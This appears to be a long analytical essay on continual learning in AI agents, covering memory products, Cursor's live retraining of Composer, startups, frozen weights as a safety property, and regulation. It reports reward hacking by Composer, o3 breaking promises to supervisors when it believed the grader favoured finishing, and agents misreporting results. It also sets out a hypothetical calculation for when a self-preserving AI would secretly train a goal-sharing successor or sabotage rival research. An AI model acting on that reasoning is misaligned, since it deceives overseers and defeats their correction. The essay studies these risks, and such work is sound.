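Continual learning may take longer to study than most problems in AI. Researchers can test a faster training method in an afternoon, but to find out whether an agent becomes a better accounts clerk over three months without losing its other abilities, they have to watch it for three months or simulate the office and risk leaving out something important. They could run many trials at once, but each would still take three months.

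The argument is therefore a plausible reason to expect a delay of years rather than decades, but a weaker reason to expect one of months. Its weakest step is the assumption that agents can already invent, which the 2026 tests contradict. That result could change soon, because the tests mostly used models from mid-2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

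### Whether a successor would share its maker's goals

An AI that wanted power for its own purposes would also have difficulty checking whether a successor shared those purposes. Suppose an agent secretly aims to control the electricity regulator and trains a successor that understands the regulator better. The agent can measure whether the successor predicts the board's decisions, but it can't easily measure whether the successor will still pursue the same aim once in charge. AI developers have the same problem with their own models.

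The two routes carry different risks. A successor built from scratch will share the agent's goals only if its training happens to produce them. A copy with slightly changed weights probably keeps most of those goals, but the changes add up. In SEAL, the model lost a little of its earlier knowledge with each edit. That experiment measured factual knowledge, and goals might be easier or harder to lose.

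If each update has an independent chance c of altering the goals in a way that matters, the chance that they survive n updates is

(1 − c)ⁿ

With daily updates for a year, they survive 3% of the time if c is 1% and 96% of the time if c is 0.01%. An agent would have to know which value of c was closer to the truth, and it could not reliably find out using current methods for inspecting weights.

The agent would have one advantage over human developers, who have to describe the goals they want, because it could use itself as the example. It could compare its own choices with the successor's in thousands of invented situations and train away the differences. But two systems can agree in every test and still disagree in a situation that nobody tested. A capable successor might also recognize the tests and give the answers its maker wanted.

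This might persuade a cautious AI to keep its weights as they are and rely on notes, at the price of learning less. It would not deter an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon anyway. Let q be the chance that a secretly trained successor shares the AI's goals, d the chance that people discover and stop the attempt, and r the chance that those goals survive if the AI does nothing. If the AI cares only about whether its goals survive, and discovery would end any hope of that, it gains by trying when

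(1 − d) × q > r

With q at 30% and d at 50%, the left side is 15%. An AI that expected to lose its place within months, with r at 5%, would take the risk, while one secure in its position, with r at 40%, would wait.

The secure AI might even have a reason to obstruct the research. If a company asked it to develop models that learn on the job, those models could become rivals with different goals, so the AI might secretly do the work badly. The company would then have to tell sabotage from ordinary failure. Epoch's researchers had the full records of two agents that misreported their results, but still could not say how much of the misreporting was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

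## Products that learn from use, and the money behind them

Businesses can already buy AI systems that improve as people use them. Most of these products leave the model's weights frozen and save text for later sessions. A few companies retrain a model on what its users do, in one case several times a day.

### Instruction files, skills and saved memories

The products that save text differ mainly in who writes it and when the model reads it again.

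| Kind of text | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Usually a person | At the start of every session |
| Skill file, which describes a procedure | A person, or an agent that has worked the procedure out | When a task seems to call for it |
| Saved memory | The model, during or after a conversation | At the start of a session if it is short, otherwise when the model looks it up |

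Saved memories are the hardest to do well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that a model writing a note for a fresh copy of itself has to work out what it knows that the copy wouldn't, and predict how the copy will respond to the note. ChatGPT's first memory feature saved many irrelevant details. Models can also misuse accurate notes. The essay reports that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tends to treat anything at the start of its context window as important and mentions it where it isn't relevant.

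The essay suggests training models to write and use notes better. After each task, the model would write its notes, and new copies would then use them on other tasks, most of them similar but some unrelated. The reward would be roughly

total score of the new copies − penalty for the length of the notes

A copy that applied the notes to an unrelated task would lose points, so the model would also learn when to ignore them. This idea is untested, but AI companies already have a reason to do something like it, because agents depend on their own summaries whenever a session exceeds the context window.

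Anthropic sells a more elaborate memory to companies that run agents on its platform. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the memories are ordinary files. A company can give all its agents read-only access to one set of files and let each agent write to another set. The building firm could keep its payment rules in the first set while its accounts agent recorded suppliers' habits in the second. A log records which agent and session made each change. If the agent saved a forged account number, someone could trace the change and restore the earlier version.

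In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature it calls dreaming, at first as a preview that developers had to request. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that a separate process runs between sessions and reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions. The process then builds a new memory without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the old one intact. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that it also looks for recurring mistakes and methods that several agents have converged on. Customers can apply the changes automatically or review them first. Dreaming is a small version of the pooled learning that Dwarkesh Patel expects, but it stores what agents learn as text instead of changing the model's weights.

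Customers report large gains. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, credits memory with 97% fewer errors in its agents' first attempts, at 27% lower cost. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, found that dreaming raised its agents' completion rate about sixfold in tests, which means they had completed at most about 17% of those tasks before. The agents remembered, among other things, workarounds for particular file types, which are easy to write down and needed repeatedly.

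These figures come from Anthropic's announcements, which don't describe the tasks or the comparison, so they are weaker evidence than the smaller gains on benchmarks. But the figures and the benchmark results could both be accurate, because companies probably buy this kind of memory for work where the same problem keeps coming up.

### A new model every five hours

Cursor changes the weights of its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

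1. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, including how they responded to it.
2. The software turns those responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights, and makes the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
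5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulated programming environments. But people are much harder to simulate than computers, and training on real use avoids having to simulate them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor gives another reason to train on real use, which is that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and may then behave differently.

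Cursor tested the updates to Composer 1.5 by comparing groups of users. The model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. This is good evidence that a company can improve a model by updating its weights with data from real work, although the gains in quality are small. The quality measures also depend on what users accept, so if a programmer doesn't notice a security flaw and leaves it in the code, the edit counts as a success.

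Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It has to issue a correctly formed command to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer received no penalty for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Asking is often right, but this reward never pushed the model back towards editing. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

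Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk in live training but also easier to detect, because real users complain when their work isn't done. This is plausible for broken commands but less convincing when users can't judge the result. In both cases, Cursor's engineers had to fix the scoring.

Composer also differs from a new employee in what it learns. It picks up what programmers in general prefer, and one office's correction is a tiny part of its data. Jackson and colleagues explain that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches. In a made-up example, an update takes two billion tokens and one firm's programmers produce ten million a day, so the firm would need 200 working days to collect enough for one update of its own. This is why fast updates don't make a model sample-efficient.

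Longer tasks will make the timing harder too. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the feedback concerns the current version. If an agent worked alone for a day before anyone checked the result, Cursor could have released four newer versions in the meantime. The company expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since users would be judging finished work, and it is adapting the cycle to suit.

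### Retraining for one company

Trajectory, a startup founded by former Google DeepMind and Apple employees, wants to do for other businesses what Cursor does for itself. WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes its work for Decagon, which makes customer support agents. When an agent fails, for example by passing a customer with a simple return to a human, Trajectory records the case and uses it to help retrain an open-weight model, as often as once a week. Trajectory claims that the retrained models beat the leading companies' models on narrow tasks.

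Trajectory's method builds on self-distillation from feedback, the technique from Hübotter and colleagues described earlier. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Trajectory has extended the technique to experience from versions of the model that are no longer in use. This addresses the timing problem Cursor expects, and would matter even more in customer support, where a complaint may arrive days later.

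WIRED raises the objection that a model which changes once a week and stays fixed in between isn't truly learning continually. Michael Elabd, one of the founders, replies that the company hopes to update the model daily or even after every interaction. The frequency seems a minor problem, since a clerk who improved only at weekends would still be learning on the job. A more serious limit is that people build the pipeline and decide what counts as a failure, which is often unclear outside programming.

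Some large developers also sell tools that let customers change a model's weights. According to Transformer, Google's Vertex AI lets companies adapt Gemini models with LoRA add-ons, which work better for modest changes than for teaching large new skills. The customer gets a specialised model, but that model doesn't automatically keep learning from use.

### What became of the promises for 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, a researcher at Google, whether the ideas behind Hope might be enough, he said he doubted it.

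Anthropic then offered companies better external memory. OpenAI did something similar when it let Codex keep notes and search its earlier context windows. Rakuten describes its agents as learning continuously in production, and it might consider Douglas's prediction fulfilled. Patel presumably would not, since he asks for more than well-kept notes.

### Oak Lab and its rivals

Some researchers think neither notes nor retraining will be enough. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026. He considers current deep learning weak and inefficient, and wants to replace much of it.

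In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders start from what they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that needs constant updating. They therefore call it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, which models or simulators generate. The hypothesis is a good reason to expect any fixed body of knowledge to go out of date, but it doesn't show that the updates must be to the weights, since an agent can also revise its notes.

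Oak Lab's first technical claim concerns noise. In the simplest network, the usual training method changes each weight by

step size × error × input

with one step size for all the weights. An older algorithm of Sutton's, IDBD, gives every weight its own. It raises a weight's step size when recent changes keep going in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out.

Suppose an agent predicts how late a client will pay from two inputs, the size of the invoice and whether it rained. Both inputs are 1, the error is 2 and the step size is 0.1. The usual method changes both weights by 0.2, so the agent wrongly learns that rain affects payment. If IDBD has reduced the step size for rain to 0.001, that weight changes by only 0.002. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in Oak Lab's tests, a version for neural networks called NetworkIDBD found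 the real pattern in data that was too noisy for the usual method.

This would be useful for learning on the job, because there is nothing to learn from most of what happens in an office on a given day. The method also learns one step at a time without storing or replaying old data. But it is still far from Oak Lab's goal of an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts. A human brain uses about that much power, while a single H100 chip can draw around 700 watts.

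Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network. His group designed it mainly to keep networks able to learn new things rather than to preserve old abilities, so researchers still need to demonstrate his claim in a large model.

Investors have nevertheless backed the company. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026) reports that in November Javed announced a funding round of undisclosed size, led by Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Amplify Partners.

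Other new companies have raised money on related ideas. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a startup by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin. Its software studies how a company works and suggests different instructions, tools or models for each step, and a person reviews every suggestion. NeoCognition is building agents that become specialists by modelling the field they work in, according to Creative Collaboration's *NeoCognition’s $40M bet on self-learning AI agents* (2026). The investor Radical Ventures lists a funding round for Prime Intellect beside an essay on "owning the learning loop". Trajectory raised $45M in its second round, according to TrustList's *Trajectory raises $45M Series A for a self-serve post-training platform*.

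| Company | What it mainly changes | Funding rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Weights | $130 million |
| Noeri | Instructions, tools and choice of model | $110 million |
| Trajectory | Weights | $15 million, then $45 million |
| NeoCognition | The agent's model of its field | $40 million |
| Oak Lab | The learning method itself | Undisclosed |

The funding shows that investors think the problem is valuable, but it is weak evidence of which solution will work. Sequoia, for example, has backed three companies whose approaches differ so much that at least one is likely to be wrong. It led Trajectory's second round, which pays for retraining existing language models. It also backed Oak Lab, whose founders think such models cover only about a quarter of intelligence, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a system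 that would discover everything through its own experience, without pre-training.

### Who would gain from changing weights

AI companies may want models whose weights change with use, because this makes it harder for customers to leave. A customer can move an agent's notes to a rival's model in seconds, but a LoRA add-on for Gemini is useless on any other model. A firm that left would lose what the add-on had learned and have to train a new one.

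Customers have the opposite interest, and startups are selling products that serve it. Choi and Guestrin compare a centralised AI to a consultant who also advises all your competitors and can change the terms at any time. Noeri promises that customers will own the systems they build. Its founders got the idea while helping a Stanford immunology team. They trained a small model to direct OpenAI's older ones, and the combination did better than GPT-5 on the team's projects. A firm with unusual private knowledge could therefore benefit from its own model even without having the best general one.

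Saving labour is another incentive. Companies now hire engineers to work in customers' offices and adapt AI systems to each job, which is the cost Patel objected to. Elabd wants Trajectory's product to improve without these engineers. Cursor's experience suggests that some of this work would remain, because someone has to notice when the model is exploiting the reward. But an engineer who repairs a reward may help thousands of users, rather than only the one firm whose instructions they would otherwise rewrite.

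### What holds companies back

Training on customers' work can expose it. If an AI company trained one shared model on two rival builders' invoices, the model might reveal one builder's prices to the other. AI Engineer reports that Trajectory's customers decide which data are used for training. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam, another founder, discussed how to learn from interactions without training on customer data. Users may also teach a model badly, on purpose or by accident. A supplier that kept approving its own inflated invoices could train the accounts agent to accept them.

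Separate weights for each customer would keep customers' data apart, but they would add to serving costs and require far more testing. Cursor's shared model, updated at most every five hours, needs no more than 1,752 rounds of tests a year (8,760 hours ÷ 5). A company that updated a separate model every week for each of 1,000 customers would need 52,000. Choi herself warned in January 2026, before Noeri launched, that learning after release could invalidate earlier safety tests.

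New models are a further problem, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes, because a customer's weight changes have to be trained again each time. Let b be the monthly benefit of custom weights over notes, m the number of months until a better model replaces the old one, and c the cost of training and testing. The custom weights are worth having if

b × m > c

If b is £1,000 and c is £2,500, they pay for themselves when the next model is three months away but not when it is two. Rapid progress in frozen models therefore makes customising any one of them less attractive.

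So far the evidence favours external memory for most businesses. A firm can add a note in a minute, delete it if it is wrong and keep it when a new model arrives. Changing a model's weights has worked best for Cursor, which has very many users doing similar work and usually gets feedback within an hour. A finance ministry has neither that many similar users nor such quick feedback, so Cursor's training cycle and Trajectory's weekly retraining would have little data to use there.

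Harvey could help settle how much a model's notes leave out, since it uses Anthropic's memory and is also a Trajectory customer. If it gave two copies of the same open-weight model three months of legal work, one with notes and the other with weekly retraining, lawyers could compare them on unfamiliar cases.

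## Frozen weights as a safety property

A company that lets its model's weights change with use, as Cursor does, loses some of the protection that frozen weights provide without extra work. How much it loses depends on how much the weights can change and whether people can read and undo the changes.

### What freezing gives for free

When a government institute tests whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, it tests the same weights that the public will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the results remain valid after release only because the weights are the same. In its main example, a coding assistant refuses to write malware during testing, then learns from its users for six months. Some of them are security researchers with good reasons to discuss how attacks work. By the end, the assistant knows much more about attacks than it did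 during testing, although nobody meant to teach it.

Safety training also comes last. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a 2026 series on language-model agents, calls this the last-mover advantage. The developer chooses the final training material, which can include many examples of refusing dangerous requests, and no later training overwrites what the model learns from it. If the model kept learning on the job, that learning could erase its safety training. The habit of refusing is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so catastrophic forgetting can affect it too.

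Frozen weights also help preserve the effect of data filtering. Developers can remove texts about weapons from the pre-training data, and a frozen model can take in only a limited amount of such material in one session. A model that kept learning could permanently learn it from a user, who might supply it in pieces too small for a filter to detect.

Finally, a frozen model's errors don't build up in its weights. Talking a chatbot into a bad answer doesn't change its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model that keeps learning could gradually stop refusing requests without anyone attacking it. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. A model that kept training on user satisfaction would learn that people who object are usually honest, and over thousands of conversations it would give in more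 easily.

However, freezing a model's weights preserves its faults as well as its safety training. One such fault was Claudius's tendency to give discounts too readily in Anthropic's office shop. Testing the same weights that are deployed is also not enough if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

### What external memory has already changed

An agent with frozen weights and a notes file is not quite the same system after three months of work. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system's output as a draw from

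p(· | z, x)

where x is the current input and z is everything the system carries over from earlier, including its notes and its weights. If z never changes, a test before release describes every later session. In an agent that keeps notes, z changes every day even though the weights do not.

Pacchiardi and colleagues count notes, and even learning within a session, as continual learning that should worry evaluators. Long conversations can already weaken a model's refusals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative separates weight changes from these other forms of learning, because people can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

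Both views are partly right. Notes have already made pre-release tests less informative and let some errors persist, such as Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from its suppliers. But the weights still haven't changed since safety training.

Evaluators could give an agent a realistic set of notes before testing it. According to the essay on safety and alignment, this probably would not fully solve the problem, because months of real work produce chains of events that are hard to invent. An accounts agent might note in March that a supplier had lied, stop answering its emails in April, and record in May that this had saved money. Testing the agent with a file of unrelated facts about suppliers would not show what it had learned from that sequence.

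### Training on work that nobody has checked

Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. An agent that trains on its own job has no such protection, because the job's incentives become its training goal. The essay compares such an agent to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative after years in sales.

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning can be described with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its simplest form is

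change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how strongly a response shows some trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies the share of responses like it, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which measures whether w and z rise together.

Suppose half of the accounts agent's emails flatter the reader. Suppliers reply faster to these, so a reward for fast replies multiplies the share of flattering emails by 1.2 and the share of plain ones by 0.8. The covariance between flattery and these factors is 0.1 and the average factor is 1, so the share of flattering emails rises from 50% to 60% after one update. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

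Loopholes in a task have a similar effect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with different flaws, such as a poor measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Few real jobs have a perfect measure of success, and Cursor's model found two loopholes even though engineers were watching the results.

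### What o3 did for its grader

A model may also learn, more generally, to do whatever earns reward from its grader, the process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

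The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

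rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader favours the opposite

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
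| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the other when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. An evaluation that obviously rewarded honesty would therefore have ranked the more dangerous version higher.

The late version also sided with the grader more often on harmless questions of coding style. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. In a separate test, another model that had been trained to cheat was far more sensitive to the grader than the original, with an average difference of 86 points compared with 33. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, adds that a second, weaker cheating model changed much less.

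An agent that trained on its work would also have a grader. If the accounts agent sought reward, and got more of it when fewer suppliers complained, it would have a reason to hide its mistakes from them.

But the o3 experiment involved a developer's own training run, not learning on the job, and the effect may not be general. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found only small, gradual changes inside the models it examined, mostly in features that control formatting. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't make every model a reward-seeker, though a small internal change could still matter if it affected the model's goals.

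### Why varied work might make this worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. Such measurements could help researchers test arguments about when reward-seeking will spread.

One such argument comes from *Physics of RL*, an earlier post that uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A model trained on one kind of task can learn what that task requires, but a model trained on a thousand kinds gets less practice at each, while all of them let it practise working out what the grader wants. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking took over. This result depends on assuming that reward-seeking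 gives the model an advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* describes several of the toy model's assumptions as strong and unrealistic.

If the hypothesis is right, the pooled learning that Dwarkesh Patel expects would carry more of this risk than learning in a single office. No one has yet run the experiments needed to test this on agents at work, which would have to compare agents trained on one job with agents given the same amount of training across many jobs.

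### Conclusions that last

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. The essay on safety and alignment draws on what Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people do this when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare. The result can be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or terrible, such as concluding that it would be right to kill everyone to end suffering.

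Several things could prompt an agent to reconsider its values. Its instructions may conflict or fail to cover a new situation. Its developer may ask it to reflect, as Anthropic asks Claude to, hoping that Claude will come to endorse its values as its own. A new view of the world can also have moral consequences. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and concluded that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's.

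For example, the building firm might tell its accounts agent to save money and treat suppliers fairly. After a difficult week, the agent might conclude that fairness matters only because angry suppliers charge more. Without a memory, it would lose this conclusion at the end of the session. If it wrote the conclusion down, it might treat the note as a settled rule the next morning, but the finance director could read the note and object. If the conclusion changed the agent's weights instead, she would have no note to read.

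Some researchers doubt that agents will question their goals in this way, since an agent can think about how to achieve something without asking whether it is worth achieving. But the essay argues that planning involves choosing between smaller goals, so a capable agent will get used to questioning goals of some kind. This is a good reason to expect agents to revise their smaller goals, but a weaker one for their deepest goals. The essay presents no experiment in which an agent's deepest goals changed through reflection on the job.

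In a toy experiment from *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a model with 2 billion weights answer 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and choose its own reward for each answer from 0 to 9. Zhong repeated this training 60 times with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order. One version claimed to have feelings like a person's, another became a loyal supporter of a political party, and another praised its own answers as perfect. The model was tiny and had no job, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a capable agent would change its goals. But it suggests that training without outside standards can lead to very different results from the same starting point.

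### Values that spread between copies

If copies of an AI read and wrote the same memory, one copy's values could spread to many others without human help. At present, a chatbot usually needs people to spread its values. Adele Lopez, a writer on AI, has described "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopt and that encourage users to post prompts which bring out the same character in other chats.

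Alex Mallen argues that the values most likely to spread are also among the most dangerous. Unlike a copy that cares only about its current task, a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape later copies, so its values would appear in shared memory more often than their original frequency would suggest.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face show how quickly shared notes can spread a false belief and a plan based on it, but they are weaker evidence that notes can spread values. Values might also spread through channels that nobody could read, since *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass to a model through another model's scores. Mallen's argument still needs a direct test. Researchers could give one copy of a model an unusual long-term goal and see whether other copies acquire it from their shared memory.

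If everything an agent has learned is in readable files, it could start another agent with copies of them, without having to steal any weights. The essay still considers opaque shared memory the greater danger, because people can at least search files for signs of the problem.

### Bounded and unbounded updates

According to the essay, all these risks are much more serious when updates are unbounded and unreadable. Updates are bounded if they can move an agent only a limited distance from the version its developer tested, and readable if people can see what the agent has learned. Both are matters of degree. A short notes file is bounded and readable. A small add-on to the weights is bounded in size but hard to read. Nightly training that can change every weight, with no limit on the total change, is neither bounded nor readable.

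The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a formal limit on drift, with a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from its tested state. How long an evaluation would then last depends on whether the updates cancel out. Suppose each daily update moves the weights by a distance d. After n days, the total distance is about

d × √n if the updates point in random directions

d × n if they all point the same way

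Suppose each day's update moves the weights a distance d, and a safety evaluation remains valid until they are 30d from where they started. The evaluation then lasts about 900 days if the updates point in random directions, but only 30 if they all point the same way. A job that rewards the same bad habit every day is closer to the second case. Distance is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a small change to certain weights might remove a model's refusals, while a much larger change to others might affect only its prose.

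The Initiative therefore also suggests that, after each update, researchers check the features, or parts of the network, that produce refusals. If they had identified 50 such features, they could look at those 50 instead of trying countless prompts. But the methods for finding features assume a model that doesn't change, and researchers can't yet track features reliably as a model learns. Other suggestions are to log every update and to keep the parts of a model that encode safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn.

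Lasting updates could make agents harder to monitor in general, though memories in plain language would give monitors more to read.

According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if readable notes are enough for most office jobs. They might keep such agents for their own hardest research problems. But developers of open-weight models would probably release some anyway, and if those agents were much more capable, other companies would face pressure to do the same.

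### Evaluating how a system changes

*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, warned that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same. Testing a learning agent again after every update would restore the old guarantee, but this is impractical if each of a million users has a slightly different agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study trajectories instead, meaning the paths that an agent's abilities and tendencies can take as it learns. Their method has five steps:

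1. Evaluators put copies of the agent through long series of simulated sessions. In some they decide every input in advance, in others simulated users react to the agent, and in others the agent chooses what to do next.
2. The agent receives feedback and learns in the same ways as it would after release.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause its learning and test what it can do and how it tends to behave.
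4. They use the results to train a predictive monitor, which takes an agent's current state and its coming experiences and forecasts how its behaviour will change.
5. After release, the monitor estimates where each agent is heading and how certain the forecast is, so that people can intervene early.

For the accounts agent, evaluators might simulate a year at 500 building firms, some with dishonest suppliers, and test every simulated month whether the agent would still report its own mistakes. If agents that worked under impatient managers often stopped reporting their mistakes by the autumn, the monitor could warn a real firm with similar managers in the spring.

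Nobody has yet built the full system for general-purpose agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour will shift as evidence accumulates in its context window. They also identify two obstacles that may have no complete solution.

One is chaos. In weather and other chaotic systems, a tiny difference between two starting states grows exponentially:

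difference after t sessions = δ × e^(λt)

where δ is the initial difference and λ is its rate of growth. If λ is 0.1 and δ is a thousandth of the difference that would matter, forecasts are useful for about 69 sessions. Measuring the agent's starting state ten times as precisely would extend this to only 92. These numbers are invented, and researchers don't know whether learning agents are chaotic. Zhong's 60 runs are at least consistent with the possibility.

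The other obstacle is that an agent's behaviour may settle into one of several stable patterns, including some that never appear in the simulations. Suppose all 300 simulated agents turn out well. If they are a random sample of real ones, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the share of agents that turn out badly is below about 1%. With a million users, almost 10,000 agents could still turn out badly. An attacker can also look for unusual experiences that the evaluators never tried.

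Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing agents to avoid these problems. A developer could limit how much an agent learns before its next check, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses learning, or reverses it, when forecasts become unreliable. Another option is an update rule U that brings different states closer together:

‖U(z₁) − U(z₂)‖ ≤ k × ‖z₁ − z₂‖, with k below 1

If k is 0.9 and two agents receive the same inputs from now on, at most about 0.5% of the difference between them remains after 50 updates. This would make them much easier to predict. But that difference is what each had learned earlier, so the rule also makes an agent forget whatever its later work doesn't repeat. A clerk who forgot a supplier's second name after a few months without hearing from them would be predictable but not very good at the job. A developer might apply the rule to an agent's general tendencies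 and store facts in a database instead.

### What learning could add to safety

A frozen model repeats its mistakes until its developer releases a new version. If an agent behaved badly in a situation nobody had foreseen, continual learning might let the developer correct it within hours. This could work better than the usual quick fix of adding another line to its instructions. According to the essay, a method that is good at teaching an agent new skills may not be good at teaching it better values.

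A little safety training in each update might also counteract drift. OpenAI trained a model on mostly ordinary reinforcement learning data, plus a small amount that rewarded beneficial traits, and its behaviour also improved on tests outside that data. The experiment used a normal training run, so it doesn't show that the same mixture would counteract a year of bad incentives at work. But it makes the essay's suggestion of continued character training more plausible. Cursor already retrains and tests its model every few hours, and a company could add this kind of data to a similar cycle.

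An agent that learned from people might also understand better what they want. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea. In its model, an agent that keeps learning from human rewards eventually performs a task as often as people reward it in each situation. It always acts where people always approve, never acts where they never do, and acts some of the time where they disagree. After t rounds of learning, each situation on which people disagree adds an expected loss of about

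1 / (2t)

Ten times as much experience therefore reduces the loss to a tenth. This is a useful result about learning from approval, but people sometimes approve of things that harm them. The accounts agent's manager, for example, may reward a report that hides bad news, and an agent that learned perfectly from her would learn to hide it. The better an agent learns from rewards, the more it matters that those rewards reflect what people would want if they knew all the facts.

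Memory could also help people hold agents to account. If an agent is asked why it paid the wrong supplier in January, it may no longer have its reasoning from that day. A detailed record would let an honest agent explain what happened, and would give investigators something to check if a dishonest one lied.

### Rules that assume a finished model

Under the EU AI Act's definition, an AI system may show "adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may keep learning while in use. For high-risk systems that do, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For instance, a system that ranks job applicants might favour graduates of one university. If the company hires them and the system learns from those hires, it might favour such graduates even more.

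High-risk systems must pass an assessment before they go on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the system's technical documents. If the provider of the hiring system had described weekly adjustments to the importance of different qualifications, within set limits, those adjustments would not require a new assessment.

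This rule is sensible for narrow systems whose changes are easy to describe, but it is harder to apply to a general agent that learns whatever comes up in its job. A provider can't describe changes in advance if it can't predict them, which is the problem Pacchiardi and colleagues hope to solve. A vague description might exempt almost every change from reassessment, while a precise one might mean a new assessment every week.

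The Act's rules for general-purpose models depend partly on computing power. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses a similar threshold. In a Lawfare analysis, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that such thresholds will become less reliable if models gain abilities after release.

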